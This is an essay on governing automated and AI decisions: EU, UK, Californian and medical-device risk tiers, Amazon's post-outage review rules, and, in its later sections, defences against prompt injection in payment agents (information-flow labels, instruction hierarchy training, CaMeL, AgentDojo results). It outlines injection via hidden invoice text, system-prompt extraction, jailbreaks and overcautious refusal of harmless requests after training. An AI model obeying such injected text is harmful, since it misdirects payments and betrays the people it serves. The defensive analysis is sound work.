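Suppose the office could rank claims using a paper checklist applied by a clerk, a program that adds up points staff have fixed in advance, or a trained model. If all three put the claims in the same order, the claimants at the bottom wait just as long whichever method the office uses.

All three schemes cover the trained model and none covers the clerk's list, but they differ on the points program. Canada's rules apply to automation in general, and government slides on the Directive (Government of Canada) describe "computer systems" that do all or part of the analysis, which would include simple arithmetic. In the EU, the office must ask whether the program is AI. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* puts that question first in its checklist and warns that some automated decision-making systems fall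 outside the Act. The US definition covers machine learning and "other forms of artificial intelligence", but excludes common commercial products with AI inside, such as a word processor, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. An agency could argue either way about a points program.

So these laws are not purely risk-based, because a rule about a decision's origin determines whether the decision is graded at all. The Omnibus justifies this by citing risks it considers inherent to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. These risks are a fair reason for duties such as testing a model for robustness, which would make no sense for a clerk. They are a weaker reason for duties that protect the claimant from a bad decision, because clerks and checklists can be biased too. The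 rule also gives an office some incentive to choose a cruder tool that falls outside the definition, even if that tool makes worse decisions.

### How much does the advice matter?

The schemes so far treat influence as a threshold. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, or IMDRF, makes it one of two axes in a grid for software that is itself a medical device. The other axis is the seriousness of the patient's condition. IMDRF (2014) introduced the two criteria, and FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* presents the grid:

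| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | IV | III | II |
| **Serious** | III | II | I |
| **Non-serious** | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan would be in category IV, which has the highest impact. Software that only gives the doctor background information about treating that stroke would be in category II, as would a tool that diagnoses a minor rash. Each step down in the seriousness of the condition or the influence of the software lowers the category by one until it reaches the bottom, so weak influence can offset a serious condition. Shi and colleagues' rule of taking the highest score would not allow that. The offset is reasonable here because bad advice hurts a patient only to the extent that somebody follows it.

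The grid covers medical software whether or not it uses AI, but it doesn't cover a doctor's own misreading of the scan. It imposes no duties by itself, and national regulators decide what each category requires. The forum called the grid a "possible" framework in 2014 and again in IMDRF (2025), a document on software risk that builds on it.

Its columns are hard to apply because the same software can drive treatment in one hospital and only inform it in another. A manufacturer can describe a product as merely informing a doctor, but a doctor with forty patients may do whatever the product recommends.

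The benefits office has this problem as well. Suppose caseworkers' decisions match the model's estimate in 90% of claims. They may be following the model, or they and the model may be reading the same evidence correctly. To find out, the office could hide the estimates for a random half of the claims and hand those out in random order, so that a file's position gives nothing away. If caseworkers match the hidden estimate in 85% of those claims, then seeing it changed at least 5% of decisions:

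$$0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$$

The true share could be higher, because some caseworkers may have moved away from the estimate after seeing it, which would offset moves toward it in the comparison. With 20,000 claims a year, 5% would be 1,000 decisions. (All these figures are invented.) The test also wouldn't detect the longer wait for low-ranked claimants who eventually get the right answer.

Article 6(3) gives no figure for how much influence is "material", so it's unclear whether 5% would count. An EU provider also has to classify a system before selling it or putting it into service, when there may be no caseworkers to observe. The four conditions let the provider describe the task instead of measuring the influence. This is practical, but whether the task counts as "preparatory" then depends largely on the provider's own account of what the system is for. The bar on profiling removes this problem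 for the benefits office, whatever its caseworkers do. The US definition has no similar rule, so an agency that wants to stay below the threshold needs evidence of how its staff use the output. A small trial like this one would be a good way to get it.

### Whether organisations can classify their systems

The best-known figures come from *AI Act* (2023), for which the German AI initiative appliedAI classified 106 business systems against drafts of the Act then under negotiation. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and the remaining 40% were unclear. If every unclear system were high-risk, the high-risk share would be 58%. Critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement produced enough unclear cases for the study to discuss each separately.

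These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the data, notes that the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption and that most of the systems were industrial. It attributes some of the unclear results to a lack of detail in the systems' descriptions. A company classifying its own product would know more about it than the researchers did, but would also have a stake in the answer.

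The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study from the same organisation, classified 628 German AI startups under the Act as adopted but could not reach a conclusion for 69 of them (11%). Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties, 48.3% were low-risk and none was prohibited. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 23% if none of the unclear startups were high-risk and 34% if all of them were, a much narrower range than in 2023.

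The drop from 40% to 11% may partly reflect the law becoming clearer, but the samples and methods differ too much to tell. The appliedAI Institute looked only at each startup's highest-risk use, and it combined legal expertise with a language model and manual checks. Both studies measure how often specialists could reach an answer, but even a confident answer can be wrong. Neither shows whether two companies with the same product would put it in the same tier.

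The Omnibus rewrites the definition of "safety component", which is part of the test for high-risk AI, because EU legislators acknowledged that the old one was unclear. Providers could not tell from it whether their systems qualified, so it risked putting too many in the high-risk tier. The new definition excludes AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

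The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. They aren't binding, though market authorities will probably start from them. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another compliance company, predicts that most providers will get the Article 6(3) exemption wrong. Both companies sell compliance services, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but Sullivan's example is useful.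 Hiring and credit products often build profiles of individuals, and their makers may overlook that this rules out the exemption.

### From systems to single actions

Almost none of these laws would cover the accounts-payable assistant. Paying suppliers is not an Annex III use, the Canadian and US rules bind only government bodies, and the assistant is not used in medicine. These laws mainly classify decisions by how much they could harm the people they are about. A company that sends 500,000 to a fraudster harms itself and perhaps its supplier, and the AI Act leaves the company to manage that risk.

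The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted until 31 January 2026 on proposed AI guidelines for every financial institution it supervises. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says the guidelines would cover AI agents and match controls to an institution's size, activities, use of AI and risk profile. They would still apply to the institution and its systems as a whole.

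A companion white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), addresses individual actions. It is an industry proposal that MAS supported and published, so it isn't binding. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, it defines how an institution authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what is recorded at each decision. The checks run before the agent executes a task. Family Wealth Report says MAS's reason is that agents increasingly act faster than people can practically step in. A-Team Insight gives the example of an agent that handles routine payments within preset limits.

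This is much closer to what the payables assistant needs than the EU scheme, which would give the same grade to a supplier's usual bill and a large payment to a new account.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues for this kind of selectivity in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He would have a person review a large transfer to a new counterparty but let an agent assemble documents alone, and he would decide by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. He also cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for model usage. The estimate covers only one agent at one bank, and MongoDB, which sells software for agents, benefits if banks automate more. But if the estimate is even roughly right, reviewers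 account for most of the running costs when a bank sends them every action.

SAFR still depends first on an action's origin, because its checks apply only to actions that an agent proposes. If a clerk at the same bank entered the same transfer to the same new account, the bank would need another rule to stop it.

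## Rules that depend on whether a human or a machine did it

Companies also write origin rules for their own staff. In March 2026, reporters described two new rules at Amazon within days of each other. The origin rule depended on whether AI had helped with a change, and the other rule depended on which system the change would affect. Both were responses to the same run of outages, so we can ask which would have worked better.

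### Two reported rules at Amazon

Amazon's retail website failed several times in early March. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, a fault on 2 March showed shoppers the wrong delivery times and reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders, and another on 5 March reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes the second as a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out.

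The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to several factors, including AI-assisted changes. It also reported a new rule, summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon's engineers already reviewed code but had no separate approval step for AI-assisted changes.

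Business Insider then reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. According to NDTV's account of that report, engineers must get reviews from two people before changing one of these systems, record the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that applies Amazon's reliability rules. This is a consequence rule because it covers a change to the checkout system whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

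Amazon rejects much of this coverage. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, the tool drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer followed it, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. That denial does not rule out the reset, which applies whether or not an engineer used AI. Commentary such as Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless treats the sign-off rule as fact.

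Amazon has an interest in playing down AI's role because it has been pushing its engineers to use AI tools. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that an early version of a meeting document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents since the third quarter, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Both accounts could be accurate, since the document covered months of incidents and Amazon's statement covers roughly one week.

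If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, software that flagged machine-written code would have found nothing, because the AI had only given advice. The reported sign-off rule might have applied, but only if "AI-assisted" included taking an AI's advice, the engineer was junior or mid-level, and the engineer mentioned the advice. The two-person rule would have applied without anyone mentioning AI, as long as the engineer was changing one of the 335 systems. Amazon doesn't say which system it was, or whether the error was a code change. Under either rule, the reviewers would still have had to notice that the advice was wrong, and neither rule required them to check the age of the wiki page.

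The outage of 5 March is an easier case. NDTV says that, according to Amazon's internal documents, someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. An origin rule would have applied only if AI had helped with that change. The reset would have applied if the system was on the list, but software would have had to enforce it, since someone had already skipped one procedure. The consequence rule therefore had the better chance of preventing both outages. Amazon took a similar approach after an AWS interruption in December 2025 by requiring peer review for access to production systems.

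### What "solely automated" means

The best-known law that depends on whether a human or a machine made a decision is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Both conditions must hold, so Article 22 doesn't apply when a computer chooses an advertisement that has no significant effect on the person who sees it, or when a bank manager refuses a loan on instinct.

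When the article applies, the organisation may let the computer decide only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The person must also be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human step in.

Having a person make the final decision does not always avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

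The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The scoring company could then describe its work as preparatory and owe the applicant no explanation. The lender would owe one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how the score worked.

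Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depends heavily on the German court's description of what lenders did. The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", so a lender that overruled a third of low scores would be a harder case. The same uncertainty applies to the benefits office from the previous section. If its caseworkers refuse nearly everyone the model ranks low, the ranking could count as the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter.

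### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

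The Act also changed the rules for decisions that meet the definition. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now let a computer make most significant decisions alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, reach a human and contest it. The ban with exceptions survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Public Law Project objected, in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, that for everything else people would lose their right not to have significant decisions made about them without meaningful human involvement.

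LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review has two functions under these rules. It determines whether a decision was solely automated, and it is one of the protections people are entitled to when a decision was. This gives organisations an odd incentive, because a lender can avoid having to offer an applicant human review after a decision by involving a person before it. However, LOTI says that review must be more than token, and that many decisions outside Article 22 carry review and transparency duties under other rules.

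The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if a person could intervene, even if nobody ever does. Ministers can also issue regulations declaring that a type of case does or doesn't have meaningful involvement under the general test, so whether a decision legally counts as automated could change even if the process for making it stays the same.

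California's privacy regulations specify more precisely what the person has to do. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which technology does when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes three conditions for a reviewer to count as involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

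An earlier draft would also have covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human's decision, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. That would have included many advisory systems, even ones whose users think carefully about the advice. Bloomberg Law's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* links the narrower final version to concerns about stifling the AI industry, which the governor had warned against doing.

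California's rules distinguish between people and computation of any kind. After the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, removed the term "AI" from the regulations, one commenter feared that companwould escape them by calling their algorithms AI. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that replaces human decisions, including AI. A simple points-based program could therefore fall under the rules without anyone having to decide whether it is AI.

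### A person with 72 seconds

Suppose a lender employs someone to confirm the refusals a model recommends. She handles 400 in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. She sees the applicant's score but not the application. She is allowed to overturn any refusal but almost never does.

| Test | What takes a decision out of the rule | Her refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | A lender that doesn't draw strongly on the score | Probably covered |
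| UK, general test | Meaningful human involvement | Probably covered |
| UK, intelligence services | An opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision | Not covered, if such a service worked this way |
| California | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Covered |

Suppose the lender adds the full application to the employee's screen. She then has everything the Californian test requires her to consider, and the lender's written procedure can instruct her to consider it. But she may not really analyse an application in 72 seconds, and a refused applicant cannot find out whether she did. The refusal harms the applicant equally whichever screen the employee saw.

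Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, questioned this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that the policies make the situation worse, because the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and lets blame fall on the front-line worker who approved the output. He doubted that requiring "meaningful" involvement would solve this. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

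Other scholars accept much of the diagnosis but still see a use for the human. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a person in such a system may be there not only to correct errors but also to treat the applicant with dignity, give reasons or be accountable, and that lawmakers should say which job they mean. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs, among other things, the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, and suitable intentions. California's three conditions cover the first two fairly well.

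These replies answer part of Green's criticism. Someone who explains a refusal kindly may be worth having even if she never catches an error, but her presence doesn't justify dropping protections against errors. An organisation that claims the exemption should have to show that its reviewers change wrong decisions. The benefits office's trial with hidden estimates would be a first step towards showing this.

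### Machine-generated evidence in court

An origin rule can also hold machine output to a standard that already applies to people. In US federal courts, an expert witness's opinion has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires it to help the court, rest on enough data and apply reliable methods reliably. A party that offers a program's output without an expert may avoid that test. Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, the output would have to meet the same standard if it would be expert testimony when given by a witness. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the rulemaking committee's example, an AI diagnostic report offered to prove that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

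The aim is easy to defend, but the drafters have had trouble defining "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation argues in a comment letter (WLF, 2026) that the term, taken literally, covers any computer printout. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments such as thermometers, but National Law Review reports that the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, feared it would still cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. The rule would apply only when a party admits that a machine produced the evidence. National Law Review's *AI Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that this leaves out deepfakes, whose makers present them as real recordings.

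Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, has suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That would be an improvement, because it would cover a program's estimate of lost profits and leave out security footage, which a machine makes but which isn't a conclusion. The courts are concerned about opinions that nobody can cross-examine, and Roth's wording describes those more directly.

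The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment. After receiving the comments, it decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, and in June the committee above it sent the rule back for further study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a hearing in Boston on 15 October 2026, invited experts again struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

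### Open-source projects that ban or label AI code

Some open-source software projects, which accept code from strangers, have adopted much stricter origin rules than Amazon's. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, adopted a policy in May 2024 that presumes AI-generated code is legally tainted and requires written approval from its core developers. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, decided in 2025 to decline contributions believed to contain AI-generated material.

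Copyright gives these projects a reason to base rules on where code came from, regardless of how much damage a change could do. QEMU's contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project's maintainers thought that nobody could confidently certify this for a model's output. The same legal doubt applies to a harmless one-line fix and a rewrite of the security code, so sorting changes into tiers by consequence would not resolve it.

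Other projects chose to label AI-assisted work. Fedora, also a version of Linux, agreed in October 2025 to accept such work if contributors disclose significant AI use and take responsibility for what they submit. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, adopted a similar "Assisted-by" tag and require a human to sign off. Labeling is a small burden for an honest contributor, so it gives less reason to hide AI use than a ban does. It also leaves records that a project could later use to check whether AI-assisted changes cause more problems.

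### Whether AI-assisted code has more defects

A rule like the one reported at Amazon would make sense if AI-assisted code were far more likely to fail than other code. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, published its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* in December 2025. It examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and classed 320 as AI-assisted and 150 as human-only. Its tool found an average of 10.83 issues per AI-assisted change, about 1.7 times the 6.45 it found per human-only change.

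CodeRabbit counted anything its own product flagged as an issue, even though some of these issues might never cause a failure. It also had to infer authorship from signs in each change, so some of the "human" code may have been AI-assisted, which would probably make the measured gap too small. Developers may also use AI for different kinds of work than they do by hand, which could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

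*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Domenico Cotroneo, Cristina Improta and Pietro Liguori, 2025) analysed more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. Code from the three models tested was simpler and more repetitive than human code but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Human code had more problems that make software hard to maintain. The study examined the models' unedited output, not what a developer submits after editing it, and by late 2026 better models were available.

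There is some evidence that AI-assisted code was worse in 2025, though by much less than a factor of ten. A gap of that size does little to help a firm choose what to review, as an invented example shows. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a week, half of them AI-assisted, and serious defects occur in 5% of the AI-assisted changes and 3% of the others. That makes 25 defects in the AI-assisted changes and 15 in the others. Suppose also that 100 of the changes affect critical systems, half of them again AI-assisted, and that a defect there costs 100 times as much as one elsewhere.

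| Rule | Reviews a week | Serious defects covered | Share of total cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every AI-assisted change | 500 | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Review every change to a critical system | 100 | 4 of 40 | 92% |

The critical systems have only 4 of the 40 defects, but those 4 cost 400 units at 100 each, while the other 36 cost 36 units in total. The consequence rule therefore covers far more of the cost with a fifth of the reviews, assuming reviewers catch every defect in the code they review. The origin rule could compete only if AI-assisted code were far worse than the 2025 evidence suggests, or if the firm were bad at telling which systems are critical.

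### Volume, shared errors and accountability

Defect rates per change don't account for the number of changes. AI tools let engineers produce more code, and NDTV reports that this caused problems for Amazon's traditional review process. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, makes a similar point in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Having to write code by hand used to limit how much reviewers received, but that limit has weakened. But requiring senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change would give a small group of people more to read. A cap on how many unreviewed changes each engineer may have open would protect reviewers better, and it would apply equally to engineers who write a lot of code by hand. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, found a remedy that doesn't depend on whether a human or a machine did the work. After receiving many poor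 AI-written bug reports, it ended its cash rewards for reports in January 2026, which removed the incentive for everyone.

Shared errors are a better reason to treat machines differently. Suppose 1,000 clerks each decide one claim and each has a 2% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. The office should expect about 20 errors and will almost never see more than 40. Now suppose one model decides all 1,000 claims and has a 2% chance of a flaw that makes every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 20:

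$$0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 20$$

In practice the office will see either no errors or 1,000. Grading each claim separately would miss this difference, because no single claim is more serious than before. A second copy of the same model is also a poor reviewer, since it is likely to share the flaw. People can share errors too. Amazon's outdated wiki could have misled any engineer who read it, directly or through an AI tool, and a bad paper checklist would mislead a whole office of clerks. A firm could address both kinds of shared error by counting how many decisions depend on the same model, document or template and giving widely shared ones extra testing.

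Supporters of origin rules also argue that a machine can't be held responsible. An applicant can ask a loan officer to explain her decision, and the officer's employer can discipline her, but OQ could not get a full explanation from anyone. This is a good reason to require an explanation and a named person who is answerable for the decision. It doesn't require a lighter rule when a human is involved, since a loan officer who merely repeats a score can't explain it either. Fedora's policy sensibly makes the person who submits code answerable for it, however they wrote it.

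### Mixed authorship and concealment

Origin rules also need a reliable way to tell who did the work, and ordinary work increasingly has several authors. In the Amazon incident, people wrote the wiki, an AI tool interpreted it and an engineer acted on the result. A developer may accept a model's suggestion, rewrite half of it and ask another model to fix the rest. A rule that counts any AI help will eventually select nearly every change, and reviewers will again have to check everything. If the rule counts only code that a model wrote unaided, an engineer can avoid it by renaming a few variables.

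Software can't reliably tell whether a human or a machine wrote a piece of code. In *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2025), Hyunjae Suh and colleagues found that existing detectors performed poorly on code, although detectors they trained themselves did better. A false accusation also delays an honest engineer's work and may damage her reputation.

Without good detection, the rule depends on engineers disclosing that they used AI. Under the sign-off rule as reported, a junior engineer who admits using AI has to wait for a senior colleague's approval, while one who doesn't admit it goes through ordinary review. This penalises disclosure, and changes made by engineers in a hurry are the most likely to escape the rule. The company could also end up knowing less about how its staff use AI than it did before the rule. Engineers can evade a consequence rule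 too, for example by splitting a large change into small ones. But the gate can identify the affected system from the change itself, so the company doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of how they wrote it.

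## Labelling inputs by trust and tracking their influence

A company's software can record that an invoice arrived in the suppliers' mailbox, even though the company often can't tell whether a model wrote it. Source trust relies on facts like this. The software labels each item by the channel it came through and carries that label over to any summaries, drafts or payments that models and tools make from it. Computer scientists worked out the basic rules in the 1970s.

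### Denning's lattice and Biba's integrity levels

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gives every piece of data a security class and specifies which classes may flow into which others. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class that covers both. A report compiled from a public file and a secret file is therefore secret, and software can compute this from the files' classes without analysing the report's contents.

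Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) reverses the rules that stop secrets from flowing down to people without clearance, so that doubtful data can't flow up into records that people rely on. Under Biba's strict policy, a program can't read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted than itself. A looser policy lets the program read anything, but reading less trusted data lowers the program's own trust level to match.

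The looser policy suits a language model, since any part of what the model reads may affect what it writes. The output takes the lowest label among the inputs:

$$\text{label}(\text{output}) = \min\big(\text{label}(x_1), \ldots, \text{label}(x_n)\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the items the model has read. A sensitive operation, such as a payment, requires a minimum label, and the gate refuses any request whose label is below it.

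Labels can carry more detail than "trusted" and "untrusted". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list everyone who could have written the data. When two items are combined, their lists are merged. If a controller and a clerk can edit the supplier register, and a supplier wrote the invoice, a text based on both documents has three possible writers. The firm could refuse to make payments based on any text whose list includes an outsider.

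### Paying one invoice

Suppose an invoice for 8,400 reaches the payables assistant by email. The software labels it untrusted, because anyone can write to the mailbox, and labels the firm's ledger trusted. The model reads both and writes a summary with the supplier's name, the amount and an account number. The summary is untrusted because one of its sources is, even if every word is correct. The assistant proposes a payment based on the summary, and the gate blocks it because payments require trusted bank details.

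The firm can unblock the payment by endorsing those details. Ordinary software looks the supplier up in the register and compares the account numbers. If they match, it raises the trust label on the account number; otherwise, a person has to phone the supplier. The check has to be independent of the invoice, because a model that rereads the PDF to confirm the number is only copying the same digits again.

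The register must also be reliable enough to be labelled trusted. The assistant can change suppliers' bank details, so if an emailed request were enough to alter the register, a thief could add their own account, which would then pass the comparison. Biba's ban on writing upward prevents this. Any change to the register needs a separate endorsement, such as a call to a phone number the firm already had.

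A matching account number doesn't verify the rest of the invoice. The amount could be ten times too high, and the invoice also determines which supplier the assistant looks up. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore tracks influence as well as copied text, because a value may match a trusted list exactly even though an untrusted document made the model choose it. In Santos-Grueiro's system, each endorsement covers one field of one action, and the decision to act needs separate authority. The payables firm would check the account against the register, the amount against the purchase order, and the decision to pay against a record that the goods arrived.

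### Training a model to rank its sources

One way to use source labels is to train the model to respect them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The developer's system message ranked highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and then tool outputs, such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks, but should not agree to sell a car for $1.

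To train the model on instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones, the team split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, gave the parts different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction found on a web page as conflicting. To write the practice attacks, they used a second model that was rewarded for successful injections.

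Wallace and colleagues report that defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model drop its safety rules, rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests. In the payables office, an invoice might include a harmless instruction to quote a reference number, and a model trained to ignore every instruction in outside material might leave the number off.

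OpenAI has since put a longer ranking into its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. The company's own rules come before developers' instructions, which come before users', and tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training method to five levels, and overriding a higher level counts as a worse violation.

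Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, changed the model's architecture instead. The application tags each token with one of four origins, and an added component weakens attention to outside documents while the model writes. They report near-zero attack success on four sets of injection tests, and say the defence also held against attackers who could inspect the model's weights.

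Training makes the model less likely to obey instructions in an invoice, but can't guarantee that it won't. It also relies on other software to apply the right label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a labelling mistake does more damage after training, because the model has learned to give more influence to text with a privileged label. The ranking itself can also raise a label without any check, since the 2024 version ranks a model's own summary of an email above the email.

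### CaMeL: planning without reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and returns values to the program, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value by its source, and checks a policy before each sensitive call.

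For a request to pay this week's print invoice, the program might fetch the invoice, use the quarantined model to extract the amount and account number, look up the supplier and release the payment. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step or switch to another tool, because the model that wrote the program never received the invoice as input. The text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, so a check on that number's label has to stop the payment.

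Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could expose secrets. CaMeL labels a variable when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, which can also reveal something about the secret. The loop that retries a failed program runs outside the tracked part of the system, so repeated attempts could leak a secret a little at a time. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers called formalising it a crucial direction for further work.

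Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They used Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically, to prove that untrusted data can't influence a result labelled as trusted, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, as long as they contain no endorsements, which are operations that relabel untrusted data as trusted.

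Randori, an LLMbda agent, was tested against CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated applications, plants injections in the data the agent reads, and records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds.

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
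| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, checks always on | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, checks always on | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Keeping the planner away from untrusted text seems to have provided most of CaMeL's protection, since only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded even without its policy checks. Turning the checks on stopped the remaining five but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

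The comparison between the two systems is less certain. The banking suite has only 16 user tasks, so the 95% confidence intervals for task completion extend about 19 to 27 percentage points on either side of the estimates. Garby and colleagues also ran the competing system themselves, and Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

### FIDES: labels that the planner can work around

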